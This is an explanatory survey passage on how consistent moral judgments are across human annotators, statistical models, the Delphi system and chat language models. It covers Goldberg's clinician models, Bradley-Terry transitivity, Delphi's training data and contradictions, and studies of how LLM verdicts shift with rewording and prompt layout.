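Long before neural networks were in wide use, psychologists were studying models that outdo the people they imitate. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. They had rated 861 patients using only each patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

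These weighted sums predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists did in 86% of cases. The improvement was small, with an average correlation with the true diagnosis of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still predicted better than the psychologists, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting old data. He attributed it to the fact that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or distraction makes him apply his own rule unevenly, while the model applies that rule the same way every time.

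Goldberg also worked out when a model should win. Its advantage in correlation is

*G* × *R*ₑ × (1−*R*ₛ) − *C* × √(1−*R*ₑ²) × √(1−*R*ₛ²).

*R*ₛ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, and *R*ₑ measures how closely a weighted sum can predict the true outcome. *G* is the correlation between those two sums. *C* is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and outcomes that the sums leave out, so it is positive when the judge has insights that no weighted sum captures. The term before the minus sign is the gain from removing unevenness, and the term after it is the loss from discarding those insights. For the typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05.

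The gain disappeared when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise that a model would have removed. A moral classifier should likewise gain less from fitting when each training label pools many annotators' judgments than when it comes from one annotator.

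Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of similar research, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and models of those people had an estimated correlation of 0.64. The estimate is probably somewhat generous because it comes from the data used to fit the models. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable, when judges were less consistent or less expert, and when researchers gave judges the relevant facts instead of making them infer those facts. The kidney studies gave participants the facts as a list. An annotator reading a short anecdote has to infer much more, such as how close the friends are and why the phone went unanswered, so the advantage may be smaller for anecdotes.

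Zhang and colleagues found a comparable effect with a neural network and thousands of human teachers. They trained transformers on records of online chess games, excluding games by players above a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models with rating limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably those where individual players blunder in different ways and a vote would favor the better move. The advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that samples from the plain average of its teachers can never beat the best of them.

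A third model, with a limit of 1500, did not exceed that limit at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which moves varied less from player to player. In their smallest experiment, which is closer to a labelling project, five simulated labellers each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

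The models of clinicians could outperform the clinicians because the clinicians applied a sound rule unevenly, and the chess models needed a low temperature and teachers with different weaknesses to outperform those teachers. Both could also be checked against an outside standard, either a diagnosis or the result of a game, but moral datasets have no such standard. A model of moral judgments can become more consistent for the same reasons, but whether its verdicts are also *better* depends on what counts as a correct verdict, which correlations can't establish.

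### Consistency built into the model

The form of some models guarantees that they are consistent in a certain respect. The logistic models of kidney choices receive only the patients' features, as numbers, so the layout of the page and the wording of the question cannot change their verdicts. A language model takes the whole text as input, so either could change its verdict.

Developers of language models often use the Bradley-Terry model in post-training to learn from raters' choices between two replies. The model gives each option a score, *r*, and sets the probability that someone prefers A to B at σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, this rules out cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to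 C, and C to A.

A crowd can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fits these choices best when all three replies have equal scores, so it predicts an even split on every pair. A few extra labels are enough to produce a ranking that looks orderly, but any such ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair.

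One person's reasoning can also produce a cycle. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. One gave priority to years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and patients A, B and C would gain 10, 13 and 16 years and have three, two and one dependents. The rule favors A over B and B over C because of dependents, but C over A because of years. Many philosophers and economists would call this irrational. A Bradley-Terry model removes the cycle, but it provides no basis for deciding which of the three choices the person ought to give up.

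Other models can preserve cyclic preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes one that represents each reply by a list of numbers instead of a single score. It then calculates a preference between two replies that reverses when the replies swap places. In tests on deliberately cyclic data, this model captured patterns that a Bradley-Terry model could not. Designers therefore partly decide whether a trained system has transitive preferences. Even a Bradley-Terry model guarantees transitivity only among replies to the same question, and their order can still change when someone rewords the question.

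### Reasons that look like noise

Critics can object that a simple model achieves consistency by discarding reasons that people actually use. The interviews support this objection, since half of the 20 participants applied thresholds to features or otherwise treated them in ways that a weighted sum cannot express. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. A weighted sum has to count the second child as much as the first. Another participant gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. A linear model treats the choices that result from such rules as errors and does not reproduce them.

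Goldberg's formula includes this loss, and Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that it is usually smaller than the gain from steadiness. But their evidence concerns predictions of outcomes, where a discarded reason matters only if it would have improved the forecast. In a moral decision, the reasons may matter in themselves. People might not accept verdicts that ignore their reasons, even if nine in ten match their own choices.

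However, people's accounts of their reasons are not fully reliable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants with steady answers said they had used many features, but a few were enough to predict their choices. Some of the thresholds and exceptions that people describe in interviews may have little influence on what they choose.

Asking people about the same case more than once could help distinguish reasons from lapses. If someone departs from a model's prediction in the same direction each time, the model has probably missed a reason, while inconsistent departures are more likely noise. Designers could then add a threshold or an exception to the model where the data support one. More flexible models can learn such patterns on their own, but their flexibility also lets them memorize noisy labels.

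### Errors that most annotators share

Averaging reduces only what differs from one annotator to the next. If each annotator's judgment is the sum of a considered view of the case, a shift that affects everyone, and a personal deviation, then averaging *n* independent judgments divides the variance of the personal part by *n* and leaves the common shift unchanged. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of judges' decisions will reproduce any misconceptions the judges share. Omission bias is an example if most annotators judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act.

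Moral verdicts are especially vulnerable to annotators' errors because they have so few possible answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on statements by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly because the experts' errors were spread randomly over many wrong answers, so the correct answer still got the most votes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every error falls on the same answer. If each annotator had a 20% chance of answering such a question correctly, a majority of five would be right 6% of the time. Abreu and colleagues add that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so real errors are rarely independent.

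When most annotators share an error, collecting more labels per item makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. If 60% of annotators make the same mistake, it becomes the majority answer 68% of the time in a panel of five and about 98% of the time in a panel of 101. The dataset also looks more reliable as the panels grow, because new panels agree with earlier ones more often.

Voting can also magnify a framing effect. Suppose that 45.5% of annotators call an act wrong under one description and 54.5% under another, a shift about as large as McDonald and colleagues' corrected estimate implies. Perhaps only one person in eleven would change their verdict, but a model that has learned both shares and outputs the more common label changes its output every time the description changes. If 86% of annotators call the act wrong, the same shift doesn't change the majority, so the model outputs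 the same label under both descriptions.

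## Delphi and other models trained on crowd-sourced moral judgments

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021 and let anyone ask it for a moral judgment. People sent more than four million queries, and some tried to trip it up, so examples of its contradictions are easy to find. Besides training Delphi on annotators' labels, its builders had trained it on template-generated examples meant to prevent some of these contradictions.

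### Fewer judgments than examples

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues took a version already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples that they assembled from five existing datasets. Crowdworkers supplied the judgments in all five.

| Source | What the crowdworkers did | Examples in the Norm Bank |
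|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Wrote rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5 a.m. | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Wrote a moral and an immoral action for the same situation | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Chose the less ethical of two actions | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Judged whether online posts were offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Judged short, clear-cut scenarios | 20,948 |

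Social Chemistry 101 contains 292,000 rules of thumb, each of which was turned into about five examples on average. A rule could become an action, a question about that action, the same two with a background story, a statement to accept, and a statement to reject. The number of human judgments is therefore several times smaller than the 1.7 million examples. Moral Stories supplied about 24,000 actions in six forms each. Each action's label records whether the researchers had asked the writer for a moral or an immoral action.

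ETHICS deliberately leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Its labels are therefore more consistent than people's moral opinions in general, just as answers to the kidney pairs were almost perfectly stable when the choice was easy. ETHICS makes up little more than 1% of the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, so the omission did little to make that data more consistent overall. It matters more for models trained on ETHICS alone, because their high accuracy on its test cases is almost no evidence of how they handle cases that divide people.

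Scruples includes contested dilemmas, but Delphi used it only in a separate mode, in which the network reads descriptions of two actions and outputs which is preferable. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, it does not score each action separately, so its preferences need not be transitive. One published comparison ranks eating meat a week past its date as more acceptable than eating it three days past.

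### Opposites and variants made by template

Jiang and colleagues used partly automatic rules to create an opposing version of each crowdworker's judgment. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" would yield "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". They trained Delphi to respond "yes, it is kind" to the first statement and "no, it is kind" to the second. This produced 478,000 statements, half of which called for agreement and half for disagreement.

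No annotator had to judge the reversed statements, because a template generated those answers from the original ones. Someone who thinks an act is kind would presumably deny that it is rude, but people who answer both questions don't always answer coherently. Some tend to say "yes", and some read the second question carelessly. The template kept these errors out of the examples, so on this kind of question, the training data were more coherent than the annotators' own answers would probably have been.

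The researchers also varied grammar, punctuation and capitalization without changing the label, so "eating pizza", "ate pizza" and "eat pizza" all had the same one. They likewise turned descriptions into questions such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?" A network that fits all these examples learns to ignore such differences.

Both methods were narrow. Changing a verb's tense doesn't teach a network that "not picking up when a friend rings" means much the same as "ignoring a friend's call". The reversed statements changed the evaluative word but not the action, so they gave the network no direct practice in judging a failure to do something kind. Copying also meant that if one crowdworker wrote an eccentric rule, the network was trained on several versions of it that supported one another.

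### What the accuracy figures show

The breakdown in the preprint suggests that Delphi's 92.8% accuracy measures how often crowdworkers found its answers plausible. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described the figure as a match with crowdworkers' labels, which would be a stricter standard. The researchers showed each of Delphi's written answers to three new crowdworkers and asked whether it was plausible. A majority approved 91.2% of Delphi's verdicts on situations and 94.3% of its responses to yes-or-no statements, and 92.8% is the average of the two.

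A plausibility rating can hide inconsistency. When people disagree about a case, evaluators might accept "it's rude" from one version of a model and "it's okay" from another, so a model could change its verdict on every such case and still score well.

Comparisons with the stored labels were stricter. Delphi matched 80.4% of them when it had to choose between good, bad and discretionary, meaning a matter of personal choice. When the researchers combined "good" with "discretionary", it matched 93.5%. Combining them was sensible because the line between a good act and a harmless one is blurry. But a model could switch between "good" and "discretionary" with every rewording without lowering its score on the easier measure.

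Delphi's 98.0% accuracy on yes-or-no statements is more informative about coherence. If the test set keeps each rule together with its reversed version, a 2% error rate means that Delphi gave conflicting answers to at most 4% of the pairs. This is a strong result, but Delphi was trained on reversals made from the same template, so it doesn't show how Delphi would respond if a person expressed the opposite view in their own words.

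Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations by hand, starting with simple actions and adding context. Delphi's verdicts were correct on 88.7% of them, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model that was given 30 worked examples. Both models disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, but only Delphi changed its verdict when the person lived "in the middle of nowhere". GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as the context grew more complicated because it missed relevant facts, so it was more consistent than Delphi by a crude count of changed answers.

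In the 2025 analysis, Delphi's verdicts moved in the same direction as people's in 100% of these cases, and by the same amount in 74.5%. Its accuracy can still be lower, since a verdict can move the right way from the wrong starting point. The result shows that Delphi responded to facts that mattered to people. It doesn't measure how often Delphi responded to irrelevant details, which would require adding irrelevant phrases and counting how often the verdict changed.

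Training examples with context seem to be important for this ability. A smaller network reached 89.7% accuracy when trained on a mixture of simple and detailed situations, but only 87.1% when trained on seven times as many examples, none of them detailed.

Delphi could contradict itself within a single answer because it produced both a category and a written verdict. For "wearing pajamas to a pajama party", the published category is negative, but the written verdict is "It's expected".

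### Copied contradictions and new ones

Jiang and colleagues published several of Delphi's failures themselves. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan added a sequence about Christmas presents for one's own children, in an article published by Carnegie Council, an ethics organization. Some of these examples are clearer contradictions than others, and Delphi could have learned only some of them from its annotators.

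| What the question varied | Verdicts | Is it a contradiction? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicing drums at 12:00, 12:15 and 12:30 p.m. | Okay, okay, rude | Yes, unless something special happens at 12:30 | New |
| Torturing a cat "in secret", "behind other people" or "if others don't see it" | Cruel, bad, okay | Yes, the meanings are nearly the same | New |
| Performing genocide, then doing so "if it creates jobs" | Wrong, okay | Yes, on almost any moral view | New |
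| Spending $15, $15,000, $15 million or $15 billion on presents | Reasonable, okay, okay, wasteful | No, though the threshold is odd | Unclear |
| Saying that a group "has" a right or "should have" it | More rejections with "has" | Not necessarily | Partly copied |

Delphi's builders explain the genocide verdict by saying that the model sometimes changed a correct verdict when a phrase that usually accompanies good actions appeared beside a terrible one. Annotators were right that creating jobs is normally good, but the network applied that association where no sensible person would. According to Allen and Karlan, an early version also condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children, presumably because the word "violently" had a similar effect. A model can learn contradictions of its own even from labels on which the annotators completely agree.

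Allen and Karlan complained that Delphi's opinions seemed to favor the rich, but its verdicts on presents were consistent with one another. Someone can believe without contradiction that spending becomes wasteful at some point between $15 million and $15 billion. Delphi would have contradicted itself only if it had reversed the order, for example by condemning a $15 million present and approving of a $15 billion one. The Norm Bank probably contains few judgments about billion-dollar presents, so Delphi had to extrapolate and could have put the threshold almost anywhere.

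To test Delphi on human rights, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "women" or "homeless people", to make 8,094 statements. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements when they were worded like "poor people have the right to own property", and 0.2% when the researchers changed "have" to "should have". Rejections fell from about 105 to about 15, so adding "should" changed at least 90 verdicts.

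Those verdicts may not conflict. "People from North Korea have the right" to something could describe the law or what happens in practice, and a person could deny it while insisting that they *should* have the right. Jiang and colleagues think Delphi had learned this distinction. Even so, it treated groups unevenly, rejecting about 6% of the "have the right" statements about people described by wealth or class and none of those about gender or sexual orientation. The researchers counted every rejection as bias, although they acknowledged that Delphi might have misunderstood some of the sentences.

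The researchers attributed the remaining rejections to prejudices in the training data, but their attempt to fix them suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They gave crowdworkers 78,131 queries that the public had sent to Delphi, many about race, gender and other identities, and asked them to correct its answers. At least three people checked each query, and the researchers kept differing answers instead of merging them. A new model trained on these corrections, Delphi+, rejected 0.7% of the "have" statements, about half as many as before, although results for religious groups got slightly worse. If Delphi had simply copied what crowdworkers believed, asking more crowdworkers should not have helped so much, so some of its bias probably came from subjects that the original data hardly covered.

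### Whether Delphi had a stable moral outlook

A model can make scattered mistakes and still favor the same principles overall. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested whether Delphi favors consistent principles by adapting three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. Delphi could not answer on a seven-point scale, so they gave it many statements in up to ten wordings and averaged the results. They expected Delphi's principles to resemble its annotators', with some inconsistency because many people supplied the labels.

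Delphi scored personal autonomy above religious purity and community. Among five moral concerns, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest. Delphi accepted every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but none that harming someone can be justified for a greater good. Young, educated, liberal Americans tend to answer in roughly the same way, and the annotators seem to have come largely from that group. Fraser and colleagues called the outlook "surprisingly consistent", with exceptions.

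They also report individual answers for one set of 15 statements. Delphi agreed with all the originals and rephrasings, and disagreed with almost all the direct negations. For example, it accepted "I am proud of my country's history" and rejected "I am not proud of my country's history". These statements did not come from the Norm Bank's template, so the result gives the 98% figure some independent support.

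The average scores are weaker evidence of consistency, because averaging ten wordings removes the variation between them. Delphi scored 10 out of 10 for treating an action as acceptable because it follows the scriptures, but 3.5 for treating it as acceptable because it is a religious tradition. Averaging such scores can make an outlook look settled even when the underlying answers vary considerably. Fraser and colleagues also found that Delphi contradicted itself by disagreeing both that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions and that such an action "may be wrong".

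Another of their examples is less convincing. Delphi agreed that people should be loyal to relatives who have done wrong, and that an action may be right even if it opposes the family's beliefs. Both can be true, since a loyal daughter can disagree with her parents about religion.

Delphi's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas also differed from the questionnaire scores. It rejected every questionnaire statement in favor of harming one person to help others, but approved of pulling the switch in the trolley problem. It disapproved of pushing a man into the trolley's path and of the sacrifice in eight other stories. Many people, including the philosophers and other academics whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, also distinguish between pulling the switch and pushing the man, so if this is an inconsistency, Delphi most likely copied it from people.

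Delphi's judgments matched people's less closely when a story involved odd manners. Fraser and colleagues used 16 descriptions of unconventional behavior, such as a man covering a chicken Caesar salad in ketchup. Human raters had found such behavior hardly morally wrong, scoring it 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong. This may be partly because the Norm Bank puts breaches of etiquette and breaches of morality in the same "bad" category.

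The developers' updates could also change verdicts. According to Fraser and colleagues, press reports on an early version of Delphi quoted its verdict on "aborting a baby" as "It's murder", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable".

Fraser and colleagues argue that such inconsistencies are less acceptable in a model than in a person. People contradict themselves because of emotion and self-interest, and others make allowances for this. Fraser and colleagues quote Jaques's remark that an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy". A flaw in a widely used model affects everyone whose wording triggers it, while one person's lapse affects only a few decisions.

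### Contradictory inputs and consistent principles

Some critics thought the whole project was incoherent. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) distinguish between describing what people believe and prescribing what they ought to do. A description can include conflicting opinions because people disagree. But they argue that a system that answers "it's wrong" about a new situation is prescribing, whatever its builders intended. If it inherits conflicting judgments from its training data, its prescriptions will also conflict. Praising the diversity of that data therefore comes close to saying that an ideal moral model should contradict itself.

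Talat and colleagues also doubt that an average opinion could replace ethics. In their view, a society works out its morality through argument and dissent, and today's most common answer reflects only one stage of that process. They add that many of Delphi's labels were not moral judgments. For example, Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. The word "should" can refer to a person's desires, goals or obligations, so two verdicts about what someone should do may seem contradictory when they concern different questions.

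In a revised version of the preprint, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral opinion as an opinion survey does. The World Values Survey, for example, records what people in different countries think is right without implying that anyone should agree. The comparison is weak because Delphi gave only verdicts, whereas a survey also shows how much people disagree.

Their answer to the charge of self-contradiction is better, arguing that consistent principles do not require consistent starting points. Scientists often begin with conflicting measurements, then find the faulty instrument or improve the theory. Moral philosophers do something similar with intuitions. The philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi's design, proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that general principles should also correct those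 judgments, and that a thinker should keep adjusting both until they fit, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

This refutes the claim that conflicting judgments can never lead to consistent principles. It doesn't show that Delphi arrived at any, and Jiang and colleagues say that the model does not resolve conflicts in quite the way these theories require. Someone who seeks reflective equilibrium notices that two judgments conflict, considers the reasons for each and gives one up, whereas Delphi's training included no comparison of its verdicts on related questions.

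### How Delphi-Hybrid looked for conflicts

The researchers later added a procedure that does make such comparisons. Jiang and colleagues describe it in the 2025 paper as Delphi-Hybrid, a system that collects many verdicts related to one question and looks for those that fit together. It works in four steps:

1. **Break up and reword the question.** Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system separates "shooting a bear" from "save your child". GPT-3 then writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and filters remove those whose meaning has changed.
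2. **Collect verdicts.** Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Another program infers likely causes and effects of the event, and hand-written rules use these to produce further verdicts. The rules represent ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including not killing and not causing pain.
3. **Find the conflicts.** The system draws a graph in which each verdict is a point, and connects two points if their verdicts violate a logical relation. Opposite verdicts on two paraphrases would be an example.
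4. **Choose which verdicts to keep.** A MAX-SAT solver, a program that satisfies as many logical conditions as it can, selects a set of verdicts. The most common verdict in that set becomes the answer.

The solver gives each selection a score and looks for the highest. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if it keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it, and let *wᵢ* be the importance of that verdict. For each conflicting pair, *xᵢⱼ* can be 1 only if the solver drops at least one of the two. The score is

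Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*, with *xᵢⱼ* ≤ 2 − *xᵢ* − *xⱼ*.

Verdicts on the original question and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while verdicts on the parts and verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1. Dropping a verdict therefore subtracts its weight from the score and adds one point for every conflict it resolves.

Delphi's own verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was neutral. In the published graph, nine related verdicts are negative, including those on two paraphrases. If the neutral verdict conflicts with all nine, dropping it loses 3 points and gains 9, so the solver drops it and the final answer is negative.

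The formula balances keeping important verdicts against settling conflicts, so it does not always remove contradictions. Suppose that Delphi gives opposite verdicts to two paraphrases and neither verdict conflicts with anything else. Keeping both scores 6 points, while dropping one scores 4, so the solver keeps both. With these weights, dropping a verdict on the whole event raises the score only if that verdict conflicts with more than three of the others kept.

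Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged questions from the public demo, and 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank cases. The gain probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The researchers chose the difficult questions partly because Delphi struggled with them, and a different model will usually do better on cases selected for another model's mistakes. The lower accuracy on ordinary cases suggests that the added rules and comparisons sometimes overrule a correct verdict.

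Both figures measure agreement with people's majority verdicts, so neither shows whether Delphi-Hybrid's answers change less when a user rewords a question. There is reason to expect that they do, because two wordings of the same question should lead to similar sets of paraphrases, which would average out Delphi's variation between wordings. If Delphi makes the same mistake on every paraphrase, only the verdicts on the parts and the hand-written rules can correct it, and someone has to choose those rules. Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's principles to show that the method works and do not endorse them over others.

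### Other models and the missing comparison

Jiang and colleagues used 100 examples from each ETHICS task to train three models: Delphi, the common-sense model they had built it from, and the original T5. Three of the tasks group cases into sets of four or five that differ by small edits, and a model gets credit only if it judges every case in a set correctly.

| Task | Cases per group | Delphi | Common-sense model | T5 |
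|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 4 | 55.6% | 47.6% | 33.9% |
| Duties | 4 | 49.6% | 24.7% | 16.9% |
| Virtues | 5 | 29.5% | 20.1% | 1.6% |

These scores look low partly because a model must judge every case in a group correctly to get credit. A model that judged each case correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four cases in a group right only 50% of the time. A model also fails a group if it gives every version the same answer when the correct answers differ. Delphi's lead suggests that its earlier training on moral labels helped it pick out small but relevant differences. The test cannot distinguish inconsistency from consistent error, because a model fails a group whether it applies the wrong principle throughout or makes a single mistake.

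None of these results compares Delphi with the people whose judgments it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues took the Norm Bank's labels from existing datasets and had no direct access to the original annotators. Neither they nor Fraser and colleagues report giving people the same rewordings they gave Delphi. Other participants did judge the 259 hand-written situations, but those situations deliberately varied the facts. Delphi's mistakes about drum practice and torturing cats seem unlike anything its annotators would have said, but without the annotators' flip rate, we can't tell whether they were more consistent than Delphi overall. Researchers could test this by giving Delphi-Hybrid's paraphrases to a group of crowdworkers, several days apart, and training a new model on the same people's labels.

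## Language models asked the same moral question again or in other words

A chat assistant builds its reply one word or part of a word at a time and usually picks each one partly at random, unlike a moral classifier that always outputs its most likely label. So someone who asks it twice whether ignoring a friend's call is rude may get two different answers. The answer can also change with the wording of the question or the layout of the prompt, including the option labels and the position of the instructions.

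### What zero randomness hides

Random word choices early in a reply affect everything after them. If an assistant explains itself before giving a verdict, it is more likely to answer "rude" when it happens to begin with the friend's hurt feelings than when it begins with how busy the other person was. Setting the temperature to zero removes these differences because the model then always continues with its most likely word.

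Setting a language model's temperature to zero makes its answers repeatable, but they can still change with the wording. Suppose a model choosing between "rude" and "fine" gives "rude" a probability of 52% when the question mentions "ignoring a friend's call" and 48% when it mentions "not picking up when a friend rings". At a temperature of 1, two answers to the same wording differ about 50% of the time, and so do two answers to different wordings. At zero, the model always answers "rude" to the first wording and "fine" to the second. On this question it has perfect repeat stability and the worst possible rewording stability, although its probabilities differ by only four percentage points.

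In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) collected five answers to each of 500 moral questions, then five answers to paraphrases of each one, at several temperatures. Raising the temperature made the answers to identical questions less alike, but the answers to paraphrases were about as similar at every setting. Lowering the temperature therefore does little to make answers more consistent when two users word the same question differently.

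Researchers cannot be sure of repeating a test exactly, because a company can change the software around a model without changing the model. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. It answered yes 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and settings. The rates were stable within each session, so chance probably does not explain the drop. Himmelreich suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters.

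### Small edits to Reddit dilemmas

The largest test of both repeated and reworded questions is the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They gave the 2,939 dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B at a temperature of 0.4. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that the story lacked essential information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then produced 11 edited versions of each story, which led to 129,156 further judgments.

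Three of the edits were superficial. They removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. These edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Two others retold the story with a different kind of narration and flipped 24.3%. Six added a phrase meant to sway the verdict and flipped 10.8%.

When the dilemmas were unedited, the models failed to give three identical verdicts on 4–13% of them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of superficial edits is largely within this noise. But the noise figure counts any split among three verdicts, and chance produces fewer flips than splits. If a model nearly always gives its usual verdict, a flip is about a third as likely as a split. If it picks between two verdicts at random with equal probability, a flip is two-thirds as likely (50% against 75%). The table uses these two fractions as limits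 to estimate how many flips would have happened without the edits.

| Model | Three repeats not unanimous | Flips expected from chance | Flips after superficial edits | Flips after changes of narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

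On this estimate, superficial edits affected three of the four models, by roughly one to six percentage points. DeepSeek is the only one whose flips could all be noise. Some of the effect may have been justified, because not every edit was trivial. For example, one removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a story about body image. Two reviewers who checked 100 edited stories agreed that all kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

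The unstable verdicts were mostly on ambiguous dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts from each model on each of 200 unedited stories. The more a model's verdicts varied on a story, the more often edits flipped its verdict, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, though the abstract gives higher figures. Noise accounts for some of this, since a model whose verdicts vary on a story will sometimes change its verdict even when the story isn't edited.

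Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable. The published flip rates for these groups are too high to be consistent with the overall average of 12.4%, so only their order is informative. Most flips (58%) changed whether the narrator was blamed.

Adding persuasive phrases to a story is a different kind of test because they add information. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. A person might also think worse of someone so sure of himself, so these changes don't necessarily show inconsistency.

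### Does a new narrator leave the meaning alone?

Changing the narration was supposed to preserve the facts. One version kept the first person but removed all traces of Reddit, so that "AITA" (short for "Am I the asshole?") became "Am I at fault?" The other turned the story into a neutral account of "the main person". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the resulting flips as a sign that the models rely on how a story is told, though they grant that retelling can subtly alter morally relevant features such as a person's apparent intentions.

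It is reasonable to judge a third-person account differently from a first-person one. People who describe their own quarrels leave things out and make excuses, so a careful reader discounts what they say in their favor. Readers have less reason to doubt a neutral narrator, so the same description of events is stronger evidence when it comes from one.

This explains only part of the result, because the first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts and the third-person version 27.3%. In the first-person version, the storyteller had the same stake in the outcome, but the style, the forum and the question had changed. "Asshole" and "at fault" aren't synonyms, since a person can insist on their rights in an obnoxious way, or cause an accident through an innocent mistake. The researchers also gave the models new answer labels and instructions to match each version.

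The 24.3% figure therefore combines changes in narrator, question and layout, so it is not a clean measure of how stable the judgments are under rewording. It still matters to users, who may describe a quarrel in any of these ways without expecting the advice to change. A test of the narrator's effect alone would keep the question and labels fixed and change only "I" to "she". Giving the same pairs of stories to people would show how much of the effect also appears in human judgments and may therefore be reasonable.

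### Labels and instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes to the prompt, using 100 unedited stories, 25 for each of the four main verdicts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers normally use for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the same prompt was repeated, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, the most of any model, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model's consistency on repeated prompts evidently does not reliably predict how it will respond to a new layout.

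Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such choices matter more than any edit to the story. Their sample exaggerates the difference, because half of it was stories on which GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one. Those verdicts were the least stable and were much less common in the full collection. The new instructions were also slightly shorter than the old ones, so position was not the only change.

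When the researchers gave the models a story with no instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from those in the original format. This figure is less certain, because many of the apparent changes may be sorting errors. The models often offered sympathy and practical advice, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. Another model sorted the replies into the five categories, and in a check on 59 of them it agreed with one human rater only 48% of the time and with the other only 56%.

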